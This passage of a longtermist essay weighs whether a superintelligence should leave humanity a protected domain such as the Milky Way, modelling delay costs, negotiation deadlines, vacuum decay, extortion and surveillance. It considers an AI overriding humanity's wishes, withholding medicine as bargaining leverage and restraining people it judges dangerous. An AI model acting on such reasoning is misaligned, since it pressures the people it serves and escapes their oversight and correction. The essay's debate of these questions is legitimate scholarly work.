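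The same reasoning favours a human domain where the AI prevents cruelty. Suppose a human galaxy would contain 100 units of suffering without safeguards and 1 with them. If people who care only about suffering had a 90 per cent chance of winning control and preventing all of it, fighting would leave 10 units on average. A deal for safeguards would leave 1, and everyone else would keep their galaxy. Tomasik has serious reservations about settling space, but he is willing to let others pursue it and hopes they will agree to safeguards against future suffering in return.

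He admits that such bargains depend on power. Once a superintelligence is in control, people may have little to offer it, so this argument matters most while they are still choosing its goals. Knutsson gives another reason, which would apply even to an all-powerful AI. On some decision theories, an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere in a very large universe. An AI that overrode humanity's wishes should then expect more of those agents to do things it disapproves of. This reason depends on how plausible those theories are and on whether enough such agents exist.

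Protecting humanity might also reduce suffering. If humans alone died out, wild animals would take over the space they left. Knutsson cites Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, on how surviving humans may reduce wild-animal suffering. If all life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again, and aliens might settle the galaxies and cause more suffering than humans would. But Knutsson notes that extinction would stop people from spreading suffering beyond Earth, and he doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

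A superintelligence that wants to prevent suffering can do so in other galaxies much better than people can, so it doesn't need their help. People's compassion matters more if the AI doesn't share it. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI with roughly traditional utilitarian values that settles space using robots that suffer. Designing painless robots would take longer, and the AI cares more about the happy lives it could create in the meantime. People confined to the Milky Way could not stop it, so to prevent that suffering they would need a say in the AI's goals before it sent out the robots.

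## How much would be lost while humanity negotiates?

If people get a say in what a superintelligence does with the galaxies, it has to wait for their decision. It might need their consent before it sends out any probes, or an agreement about where the human domain ends. People might also want centuries of moral reflection before anyone does something irreversible to the universe. Waiting lowers t, the expected share of the opportunity that remains afterward.

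A delay in settling space doesn't have to delay anything else. The AI could cure diseases and prevent wars while people negotiated over what to do with other galaxies. Much more would be lost if people delayed building the superintelligence itself, because they would go without its help in the meantime.

### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters around the Milky Way. He assumes that the supercluster has 10¹³ stars and that a computer built around each could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, a century's delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹ a second. If only biological people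 count, and each star supports ten billion of them, delay still forgoes over 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care about safety more than anything else, including speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades uses up very little of the time available, whereas a catastrophe that prevents settlement loses all of it. He calculates that making such a catastrophe one percentage point less likely is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the resources last for at least a billion years, 10 million years is at most 1 per cent of the total.

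He calls such catastrophes existential risks. The term covers anything that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A permanent ban on using the other galaxies would seem to qualify, even if everyone on Earth lived happily under it.

### What cosmic expansion takes each year

Ord calculates that about three galaxies move out of reach every year, which shrinks the reachable universe by one part in five billion. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) denies that this justifies "a grand strategy of haste", because what matters is the relative loss. A delay of 100 years leaves t at 0.99999998, and one of 10,000 years leaves it at 0.999998. After 100 million years, about 2 per cent of the galaxies are out of reach, so t is 0.98. It falls to 0.5 after roughly four billion years. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group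 remain reachable.

These shares are nearly the same at any travel speed of at least 2 per cent of light speed. Ord estimates that a year's delay would lose nothing overall if it made the probes faster by one part in five billion.

By this estimate, leaving humanity the Milky Way would lose the AI about as many galaxies as a four-month delay. If people spent a year debating whether the AI should leave it to them, the delay would lose three times as many.

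Stars also burn fuel during the delay, even in galaxies that stay within reach. Bostrom writes that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". This waste may matter less than it seems, because stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. Ord notes that dropping matter into a black hole can turn 5.7 per cent of its mass into light, so a civilisation that could do this or something similar would lose only a small share of its usable energy to starlight.

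The AI might even want to wait before using the energy. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling as it expands. In 500 billion years its background temperature will be about a trillionth of what it is now, so the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper limit, since hardware may not work at such temperatures, and he mentions that other researchers have questioned the approach. If it did work, an AI that planned to run digital minds would need to reach the galaxies early but could leave them unused for a very long time. People could then debate how to use them without losing much, as long as the probes had already left.

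### A yearly chance of disaster

Cosmic expansion is usually the smallest danger of waiting. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that prevents the AI from ever settling space. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the wait loses 63 per cent of the expected value. The table gives t for several delays.

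| Delay | Expansion alone | With a one-in-a-million risk each year | With a 0.1 per cent risk each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.99999998 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 years | 0.9999998 | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 years | 0.999998 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| 100 million years | 0.98 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Any yearly risk above one in five billion does more damage than expansion. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, t falls below a half after 693 years.

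Waiting is still sensible if it improves the eventual decision quickly enough. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the dangers that build up while people wait against the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence. In this model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk. Binder was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

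The same rule applies to a negotiation about space. If the talks would have an 80 per cent chance of producing a good settlement now, and an 80.1 per cent chance after another year, the proportional gain from waiting is 0.125 per cent. The extra year is worth it if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, but not if it is 0.2 per cent.

The risk during the talks depends heavily on what the AI is allowed to do. If it could protect people in the meantime, it could stop a war or an engineered plague and rebuild after an asteroid strike, none of which it could do if it had to stay switched off until everybody agreed. Requiring consent only for settling space therefore risks losing much less than requiring consent for anything the AI does. Some risk would remain even with the AI protecting people, since a faction that expected to lose the argument might try to seize control of the AI.

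### Rivals who don't wait

A delay only restrains those who agree to it. If one country's AI holds back while another country's sends out probes, others may control the galaxies under negotiation before the talks end. A superintelligence strong enough to police the solar system could prevent this, but it could not stop aliens from expanding.

The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors modelled expanding alien civilisations in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They argue that humanity has appeared surprisingly early in cosmic history. One explanation they give is that later civilisations won't be able to arise, because expanding ones will have filled the universe. They estimate that humanity's descendants could meet an expanding civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each such civilisation will end up with between 100,000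 and 30 million galaxies.

Even on this model, ordinary delays lose little. Suppose our civilisation and an alien one expand at the same speed and would meet after ours had been expanding for a billion years. If ours started 10,000 years later, the border would move towards us by half the distance the probes cover in that time. We would lose about 15 parts in a million of our territory, and the loss of value would be smaller if the aliens used that territory well. The preserve would also be a larger share of what the AI could reach, but no more than one part in 100,000.

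The AI could not safely wait until it saw another civilisation coming. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would be halfway here before its light reached us. If it expanded at nearly the speed of light, we would see it only shortly before it arrived. The civilisation could also hide by delaying conspicuous engineering. But even if the AI had no warning, a delay of a few thousand years would make little difference in a race between civilisations that lasts hundreds of millions of years.

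### People who discount the future

Some people think benefits matter less the later they come. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for about a ten-trillionth of the same benefit today. A thousand years of negotiation would then seem to destroy nearly all the achievable value.

But at that discount rate, distant galaxies are almost worthless even without a delay. By Ord's figures, reaching half of the accessible galaxies would take about 30 billion years, even at light speed. A galaxy reached that late would keep even 1 per cent of its value only if the discount rate were below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, and at that rate a delay of 10,000 years would lose only 1.5 parts in a million of the value. So nobody can consistently care about most of the reachable universe and also discount steeply enough for a delay of a few centuries to matter.

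Delay is more serious for people alive now, who may die before the talks end. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch a superintelligence if only existing people count. He assumes that people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,400 years if a superintelligence keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching at once raises life expectancy unless the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone is above about 97 per cent.

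It may be better still to wait while researchers make the AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is

T = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if people launch immediately, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With p at 50 per cent, the best delay is about nine years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and about four years if it falls by half each year. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, launching at once is best, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the gain in safety. Discounting favours a longer delay because the far-off years that people would gain count for less, but it favours a shorter one if life after the launch would be much better than life today.

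In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn the most once they have the actual system to study. He deliberately leaves out the interests of future generations. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to analyse them too, but this work "might never get done". A reply in the post's LessWrong discussion, apparently his, adds that he wouldn't endorse this restricted viewpoint all things considered.

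Bostrom's paper concerns the launch of the AI rather than the settlement of space, and this distinction supports the case for long negotiations. At the death rate he assumes today, a person has about a 71 per cent chance of dying during 50 years of negotiation. If the AI is already providing the medicine he imagines, the chance is about 3.5 per cent. Humanity could therefore negotiate about other galaxies for decades without denying a generation of patients that medicine.

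### A long reflection

Ord suggests that once humanity is safe from existential catastrophe, it should spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before taking steps it can't undo. He calls this the long reflection. MacAskill describes it in *What We Owe the Future* as an ideal worth approximating, though he thinks it's unlikely to happen in full.

The fractions strongly support this proposal if the period really is safe. A 10,000-year reflection needs to improve the use of the galaxies by only two parts in a million to make up for those that become unreachable. If reflection raised the share of achievable value that people achieve from 5 to 6 per cent, the gain would make up for the galaxies lost over about a billion years of cosmic expansion. But if each year carried a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the same gain would justify a delay of only about 180 years, so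 the order of Ord's steps is important.

Hanson called the long reflection a bad idea in a 2021 blog post. He argues that people's ordinary choices add up within decades to changes that nobody can practically reverse, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. He also argues that people would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal, and that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

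His first objection is weaker against an AI that only delays settling space. The AI would have to prevent launches, but life on Earth could keep changing as fast as people liked. A small group with a veto would still be a danger. In the example above, reflection improves the outcome by a fifth, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that it never ends is below one in six.

If a superintelligence can already work out what is right, it has nothing to learn from 10,000 years of human philosophy. People might still want to reflect because they don't trust its conclusions, or because they think the decision ought to be theirs. Digital people running at a thousand times normal speed could fit 10,000 years of debate into ten. Those who stayed biological would then have to trust the conclusions of people who had lived through several hundred times as much history.

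### Why talks drag on

Even people who want to settle quickly may fail to. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that must choose between two deals. Both states would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one. They hold out until one of them gives way. If they don't settle at once, the average wait is

T = d/[r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)].

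Here d is the difference between a state's better and worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. If d is 1, c₁ and c₂ are both 5, and r is 10 per cent, the average wait is one year. If r is 0.1 per cent, it is 100 years, and as r approaches zero, the average wait grows without limit. This is because states that care more about the future have more to gain from the better deal and less to lose from another year without it.

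Fearon had trade and arms control in mind, but his formula is worrying for a negotiation over the universe. Suppose that both sides care about the far future and have only one reason to hurry, the loss of one part in five billion of the galaxies each year. With the same costs, the average wait is 500 million years, by which time roughly a tenth of the galaxies are out of reach. The share lost doesn't shrink when the bargainers become more patient, because the wait grows in proportion. If both costs are 0.5 instead of 5, perhaps because life is pleasant without a deal, the average wait is five billion years and more than half of the galaxies are gone. (Real politicians would hardly keep this up, but the calculation shows why a tiny yearly loss is no guarantee of a small total one.)

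Secrecy also makes bargaining harder. In a second version of the model, each state knows how much it loses by having no deal, a number between 1 and 2, but not how much the other loses. Even a desperate state can claim to be in no hurry, so the only way for a state to prove that it can wait is to hold out. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a state with a loss of 1.5 gives up after about 14 years, and one with a loss of 1.1 after about 57. The average wait is about 36 years.

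Fearon also finds that states settle faster when the benefits of a deal will last only a short time. If a superintelligence could enforce a boundary for billions of years, people would not have to worry about cheating, but each side would have a strong reason to hold out for better terms because the deal would last so long.

His evidence is suggestive, and he calls the assessment preliminary. He cites studies of trade, finance and arms control in which disputes over the terms often seem to have caused at least as much trouble as fear of cheating. For example, a study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit found little sign that fear of broken promises had hampered the talks.

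The model's most doubtful assumption is that there are only two possible deals. In standard models, parties who can propose any compromise and know each other's interests agree at once. Private information can bring back delays, but doesn't always, and Fearon says that bargaining theory gives no clear answer. Galaxies are easy to divide, and trade could satisfy many people who care mainly about their own neighbourhood. Disputes over principle are harder to settle by dividing galaxies. Someone who thinks it is wrong to create minds without their consent won't be content if the AI creates them in only half of the galaxies.

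### Vetoes that never end

Requiring everyone's consent would almost certainly mean a permanent ban on the plan. Even people who had no objection to it could refuse until they were given something in return. If each of eight billion people demanded three galaxies, the total would be 24 billion, more than are available. Others would refuse on principle, whatever they were offered.

A 1 per cent chance that a veto is permanent lowers t by 0.01, about as much as 50 million years of cosmic expansion would. A long process that is sure to finish is therefore usually better than a short one that might get stuck.

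A delay can also become permanent without anybody intending it. Bostrom warns that a brief pause in AI development could become a "de facto permaban" in two ways. First, people put off unpleasant things at the last moment. A swimmer who balks at cold water is discounting the future by about 50 per cent a minute, and a government might likewise decide "not today" each time a launch date arrived. Second, even without procrastination, the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades. By the time those decades were up, a new group with the same preference would have replaced them.

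Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he sees more danger of it when a single actor or an international body controls the timing. A superintelligence under humanity's collective control is such a case, because nothing would force a decision without a rival about to launch.

### Deadlines and defaults

People could avoid an endless veto by agreeing at the start on a deadline and on what happens if they miss it. Waiting until a 1,000-year deadline would lose two parts in ten million of the achievable value to the expansion of the universe, and another 0.1 per cent if the yearly risk of catastrophe were one in a million. The AI would have to be bound to act at the deadline, since people might otherwise keep extending it.

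The settlement that applies if talks fail matters more than the deadline, because anyone who likes that default can get it by stalling. If the default requires the AI to leave the galaxies alone, people who want them untouched need only refuse every offer. If it gives the AI everything, including the Milky Way, humans have nothing to bargain with. A better default would give people the whole Local Group and the AI the rest. Few people would be much worse off than under a negotiated deal, so there would be less to gain by stalling.

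Some people would never have consented to this. The default would protect their lives and resources, but it would override their wish to decide what happens billions of light years away. That seems acceptable, at least if a person's objection to a project that doesn't affect them is weaker than their objection to being killed. People who think settlement is a serious wrong would disagree, and a large majority in favour would not determine who was right.

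### First steps that people can take back

Most of the loss from delay comes from launching probes late, so the AI could send them while people were still deciding what the probes should do. Neither Ord nor Bostrom proposes this, but the physics seems to allow it. The probes would carry instructions to do nothing at their destination until they received a message.

Suppose a probe leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light and people take 10,000 years to reach a decision. If we ignore cosmic expansion, a radio message sent at that point will catch up with the probe about a million light years away. The Virgo Cluster is 50 million light years away, so people could deliberate for about half a million years and still reach the probe before it got there. If they decided against settlement, they could command the probe to destroy itself, and it would stay idle if no message came.

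This would separate two decisions that people would otherwise have to make together. They would have to agree early that the galaxies should remain available, but they could take their time deciding whether to fill them with hedonium or human colonies, or leave them empty. Fearon's results suggest that the early agreement would also be easier to reach, since it wouldn't commit anyone to a permanent outcome.

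Opponents of settlement would have reason to distrust the plan. Once the probes were on their way, supporters would need to send only one message to start settlement, and someone might forge it. The probes might also stop obeying their orders over millions of years, a risk that grows if they copy themselves. A probe that could build nothing until people sent it designs would be safer than one that already carried them, although someone on Earth could still send the wrong ones.

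Medicine is an easier first step, because it benefits people immediately and commits no galaxies. But it would also make the bargainers more willing to hold out, by keeping them alive and comfortable. The AI should therefore provide it as soon as people have agreed on the deadline, and not before.

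## Could a free human domain endanger everything outside it?

Waste and suffering in the human domain mostly stay there, so a small domain usually means a small loss. Other dangers could spread beyond it. If people in the Milky Way set off something that destroyed every galaxy it reached, it would hardly matter that they owned only one galaxy in 20 billion. Such a danger lowers p, the chance that nothing later destroys what the AI has built outside the domain. If the AI may not use force against people, someone could also exploit that rule against it.

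### Black balls

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Other physicists would soon have made the same discovery, and a few people would have used the bombs.

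Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary, and a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He sets a fairly low threshold for devastation, which is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or something equally bad. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

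Bostrom was writing about states on one planet, but an AI that protected people and could not restrain them would leave a whole galaxy in much the same condition. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At that rate, if ten billion people lived around each of the Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars, the residual would include over 10¹⁵ people. Most of what they could do would not affect p, because a plague or a nuclear war would leave the other galaxies unharmed. To lower p, a weapon would have to cross intergalactic space and overcome a superintelligence's defences.

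### A rival superintelligence

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists ten dangers that might destroy a civilisation of any size. Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, guesses that self-replicating machines are certainly possible and would have a 75 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilisation if somebody released them. He guesses that a hostile superintelligence is also certainly possible and would have an 80 per cent chance of doing so. He argues that destroying things has always been easier than defending them, so a new superintelligence could threaten even an older and better one.

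This seems too pessimistic about an AI that already occupies billions of galaxies. In a sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone leans towards thinking that basic physics favours the defender in space, and that self-replicating spacecraft may be easy to stop unless they first grow powerful in uninhabited regions. The AI would have left few such regions. A rival machine is also not a person, so a ban on harming people would let the AI destroy it if nobody was inside or nearby. The danger is greatest at the start, when a rival could still race the AI to empty galaxies.

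### Vacuum decay

Nobody knows of any defence against vacuum decay. In physics, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. Our vacuum may be only metastable, meaning that a state of even lower energy exists but a barrier prevents the fields from settling into it. If a small region crossed the barrier, it would form a bubble. The energy released grows with the bubble's volume, while the energy needed for its wall grows with its surface. The two are equal at a radius of

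R = 3σ/ε,

where σ is the energy per unit area of the wall and ε is the energy released per unit volume. A bubble that forms at this size expands, and the laws of physics inside it are so different that nothing we know would survive. According to *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025), the wall would move at almost the speed of light, so practically no warning could arrive before it.

The physicist Lev Okun, who helped work out the theory in 1974, recalls in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* that he shivered when he first thought a particle collider might create a bubble. He reassured himself that every possible collision had already happened in the early universe. Andrei Sakharov replied, "Such theoretical work should be forbidden," when Okun told him about the bubble.

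The physics remains very uncertain. The Standard Model, the current theory of particles, implies a metastable vacuum if the top quark is heavy enough. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) puts the highest top-quark mass that allows a fully stable vacuum at 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV, a unit of particle mass. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured mass as 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, which is too close to the limit to rule out stability. This assumes that the Standard Model holds at energies far beyond any experiment, and undiscovered particles could change the answer. Even a metastable vacuum should last much longer than the present age of the universe if nobody disturbs it.

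Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that high-energy collisions between a few particles would almost never trigger vacuum decay, so natural cosmic rays are safe. He can only speculate about futuristic machines that might trigger it. Rossi (2025), in *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse*, finds that small black holes speed up the decay only weakly, though some physicists had suspected a large effect.

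Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 20 physicists, most of whom had published on the subject. The physicists gave an average chance of 45.6 per cent that the vacuum is metastable. They then estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could make a metastable vacuum decay. Eleven answered zero, several because they thought nature would already have triggered the decay. Five answered between 90 and 100 per cent, because they thought a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. The paper gives the average as 18.8 per cent, but the answers it describes would average at least 25.5 per cent.

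Multiplying the two averages gives a chance of roughly one in ten that people could ever trigger vacuum decay. This is only a rough guide, since 85 of the 105 experts Stone and colleagues identified didn't take part, and the averages hide almost complete disagreement. The argument that nature would already have done it is good evidence that ordinary collisions are safe. It is weaker evidence about a machine built to create conditions that never occur naturally. (The survey's authors stress that their results have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders.)

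### One in a million per century

Suppose that people in the human domain have a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying everything within reach. There are a million centuries in 100 million years, so the chance that everything survives that long is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

After a billion years it is about 0.00005. Stone uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that if such catastrophes are possible, one will almost certainly happen eventually.

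The result depends on the risk staying the same. If the risk halved every million years, perhaps because people became wiser or the AI found better safeguards, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98.6 per cent. If the risk disappeared after 10,000 years, the chance would be 99.99 per cent.

The calculation also treats the risk in each century as independent, which is wrong if the main uncertainty is about physics. If the laws of nature don't let anybody trigger vacuum decay, that will be true in every century. So if there's a 90 per cent chance that it's impossible, vacuum decay alone can't bring p below 0.9, however reckless people are and however long they have. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* similarly argued that such catastrophes would be possible only if current physics were deeply wrong, and that Stone had therefore described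 a tail risk. On the survey's averages, that seems right. But someone who shares the view of the five confident physicists, and also thinks the vacuum is probably metastable, should expect a p well below one half.

Cosmic expansion limits the damage too. A bubble that starts in the Milky Way can never reach a galaxy that light setting out at the same moment could not reach. If a share g of the galaxies moves out of range each year, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe is r, the share that escapes is on average

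p = g/(g + r).

Ord's figures make g about one in five billion. A risk of one in a million per century makes r one in 100 million, so p is about 0.02. For p to be at least one half, r must be no greater than g, which means a risk of at most one in 50 million per century. This calculation counts a galaxy as lost even if it produces billions of years of happiness before the bubble arrives. Another commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* made the same basic point, that most but not all of the value could be lost.

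The number of groups that can act independently matters more than how much space they have. Stone's sequel quotes Ord's observation that 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century. To keep the total risk below one in 50 million, each system's risk would have to be below one in 5 × 10¹⁸. If the same people lived around a single star under one government, that government could be 100 billion times as dangerous as each of those systems and stay within the limit.

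Getting rid of humanity would remove only the risk that comes from humans. Alien civilisations or the AI's own experiments might cause the same catastrophe. If one of them would probably destroy the universe anyway, sparing humanity would lose little value.

### Settlers and hostages

People could exploit a badly written ban without any exotic physics. Suppose the designers define the human domain as anywhere that people live. Someone could then keep the AI out of a galaxy by sending one person there. Using 30-gram probes like those Armstrong and Sandberg considered, each carrying one uploaded volunteer, a single faction might close billions of galaxies to the AI. Human claims would then cover most of the universe, even though the settlers used almost none of it.

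A fixed boundary would prevent this. The AI would have to protect people wherever they went, but outside the boundary they would have no claim to their surroundings. An upload on a 30-gram computer would then deny the AI 30 grams of matter instead of a galaxy. But if the upload could copy itself and the AI could not delete any of the copies, they might eventually fill the galaxy. The AI would need to stop the copying early or take the upload home.

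People could also shelter a weapon by living around it. An AI forbidden ever to risk hurting a bystander could not attack the weapon, even if the weapon was about to destroy a million galaxies. This would give attackers a reason to surround themselves with as many innocent people as possible, so an absolute ban could put the people it protects in greater danger.

Taking hostages would be even more effective if the AI had to prevent all harm to anyone, whatever it had to give up. A kidnapper could demand one galaxy for a hostage's life, then another, and the AI would have to keep handing them over until it had none left. If the AI only has to avoid causing harm itself, it can refuse, because the kidnapper would be the one who killed the hostage. It would do better to rescue the hostage, if the ban lets it restrain the kidnapper.

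### Threats that destroy value

Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise describes the more general problem of extortion. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources for things he thinks worthless. Whether or not he gives in, the outcome is probably worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

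Threats that are carried out could be worse. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources goes to carrying them out, the rest goes to the best use, and each unit spent on a threat does w times as much harm as a unit put to the best use does good. The value of the future, as a fraction of the maximum, is then 0.99 − 0.01w. It falls below one half when w exceeds 49, and below zero when w exceeds 99. MacAskill warns that if people can't prevent threats, the future could "even end up worse than nothing".

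Humans who controlled only one galaxy would have far less to threaten with. An AI with a linear view could usually ignore a threat to create misery in that galaxy, because the loss would be negligible unless suffering had an enormous weight. An AI that accepted separate aggregation, or thought no happiness could outweigh a tortured life, would have much more to fear from the same threat, so blackmailers would benefit from knowing which moral view the AI held. But on any of these views, a credible threat to trigger vacuum decay would put all the AI's galaxies at stake.

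The AI could commit never to give in to threats. If everyone knows that it won't, nobody gains by threatening it, though a fanatic might carry out the threat anyway. In 2018, Tobias Baumann proposed giving an AI a surrogate goal, such as preventing the creation of some harmless object, which it would care about as much as preventing suffering. Blackmailers could then threaten to make the object, and nobody would suffer if they did. A surrogate goal reduces the damage from executed threats but doesn't stop the extortion, since the AI still has a reason to give in.

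Forethought's essay concludes that it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats even if this requires sacrifices, but that it is doubtful everyone would accept a legal system that reliably did so, or that such a system would be stable. A superintelligence could enforce the rules more reliably than any court, if it were allowed to.

### Watching the domain

The AI could prevent most of these dangers without hurting anybody. It could watch what people built, refuse to supply a few technologies, and dismantle a dangerous machine before anyone switched it on.

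Bostrom describes what thorough surveillance might look like on Earth. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and sends recordings to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's income. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom claims only that such surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious person could cause a pandemic that killed billions. Critics sometimes overlook this condition and read him as calling for such a system.

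How closely the AI must watch depends on how small a dangerous device can be. Some physicists in the survey imagined that triggering vacuum decay might take a particle accelerator as big as the Sun. Nobody could build one secretly, so the AI could watch for it from a distance and leave people's homes alone. A rival superintelligence might run on ordinary computers, so searching for one would be much more intrusive. Stone's sequel reports Jacob Watts's suggestion that a monitoring system could instantly delete everything irrelevant and have no power except to alert others to a threat.

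The AI would also need copies of itself throughout the domain, because a signal can take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. If people made 10,000 attempts per century to destroy everything, those copies would have to stop all but one in 500 billion attempts to keep the risk to one in 50 million per century.

### Harming people and restraining them

Whether the AI may do all this depends on what the ban covers. Restraining people here means using force or physical barriers to stop them from doing what they have chosen to do. Breaking their tools counts as restraint. Restraint doesn't have to injure anyone, as when a parent takes matches from a child.

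| What the AI does | If it may not harm people | If it also may not restrain them |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to supply a dangerous technology | Allowed | Allowed |
| Watches what people build | Allowed, unless losing privacy counts as harm | The same |
| Dismantles a weapon before anyone uses it | Allowed if nobody gets hurt | Forbidden |
| Takes trespassing settlers home | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
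| Locks up a would-be attacker | Doubtful, since prison makes most people's lives worse | Forbidden |
| Kills an attacker | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If the AI is forbidden only to harm people, it still has enough power to keep p high. If it is also forbidden to restrain them, it can only refuse to help them and try to talk them out of their plans. Bostrom's Szilard would have had trouble persuading his colleagues to stop their research, because few of them would have listened without an explanation, and the explanation would have spread the dangerous idea. A superintelligence might be persuasive enough to succeed without explaining, but designers who wanted people to be free would be unlikely to approve of that.

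Some philosophers would count constant surveillance as harm even if it never changed what anyone did. It probably would change what people did. Bostrom thinks people who knew they were always "on the record" might become guarded and conventional, and that surveillance could help despots avoid rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views. Much of this danger would disappear if the AI kept its recordings to itself and acted only against weapons that could destroy a galaxy, though people would still have to trust it to keep to those limits.

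The main difficulty is trusting the AI to decide which people are too dangerous to be free. Designers who include a harm constraint presumably do so because they fear that the AI's moral judgement might be wrong, and a mistaken AI with this power could restrain anyone who opposed it. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone admits that the government he thinks necessary would be highly authoritarian, and that his requirements for it come close to describing God. It would be safer to let the AI restrict only devices that could cause destruction outside the domain, using a list that people approve in advance.

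If only a few things have to be banned, people lose very little. Few people today resent being forbidden to own a nuclear weapon. But in Bostrom's story of easy nuclear bombs, governments have to close physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, and people may flee the cities anyway. If a black ball were that easy to make, protecting the other galaxies would mean banning most science and much of ordinary life in the human domain. Bostrom thinks other states could reasonably complain about a country that refused the necessary safeguards because it valued privacy. An AI with 20 billion galaxies to protect could make the same complaint about humanity.

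People who couldn't bear such restrictions might choose to live in a virtual world from which they couldn't affect anything outside, an option Stone discusses in his sequel. They could build any weapon and try any experiment there, and nobody would need to supervise them to protect the other galaxies. Moving people there against their will would be an extreme form of restraint, so anyone who refused to go would have to accept supervision.
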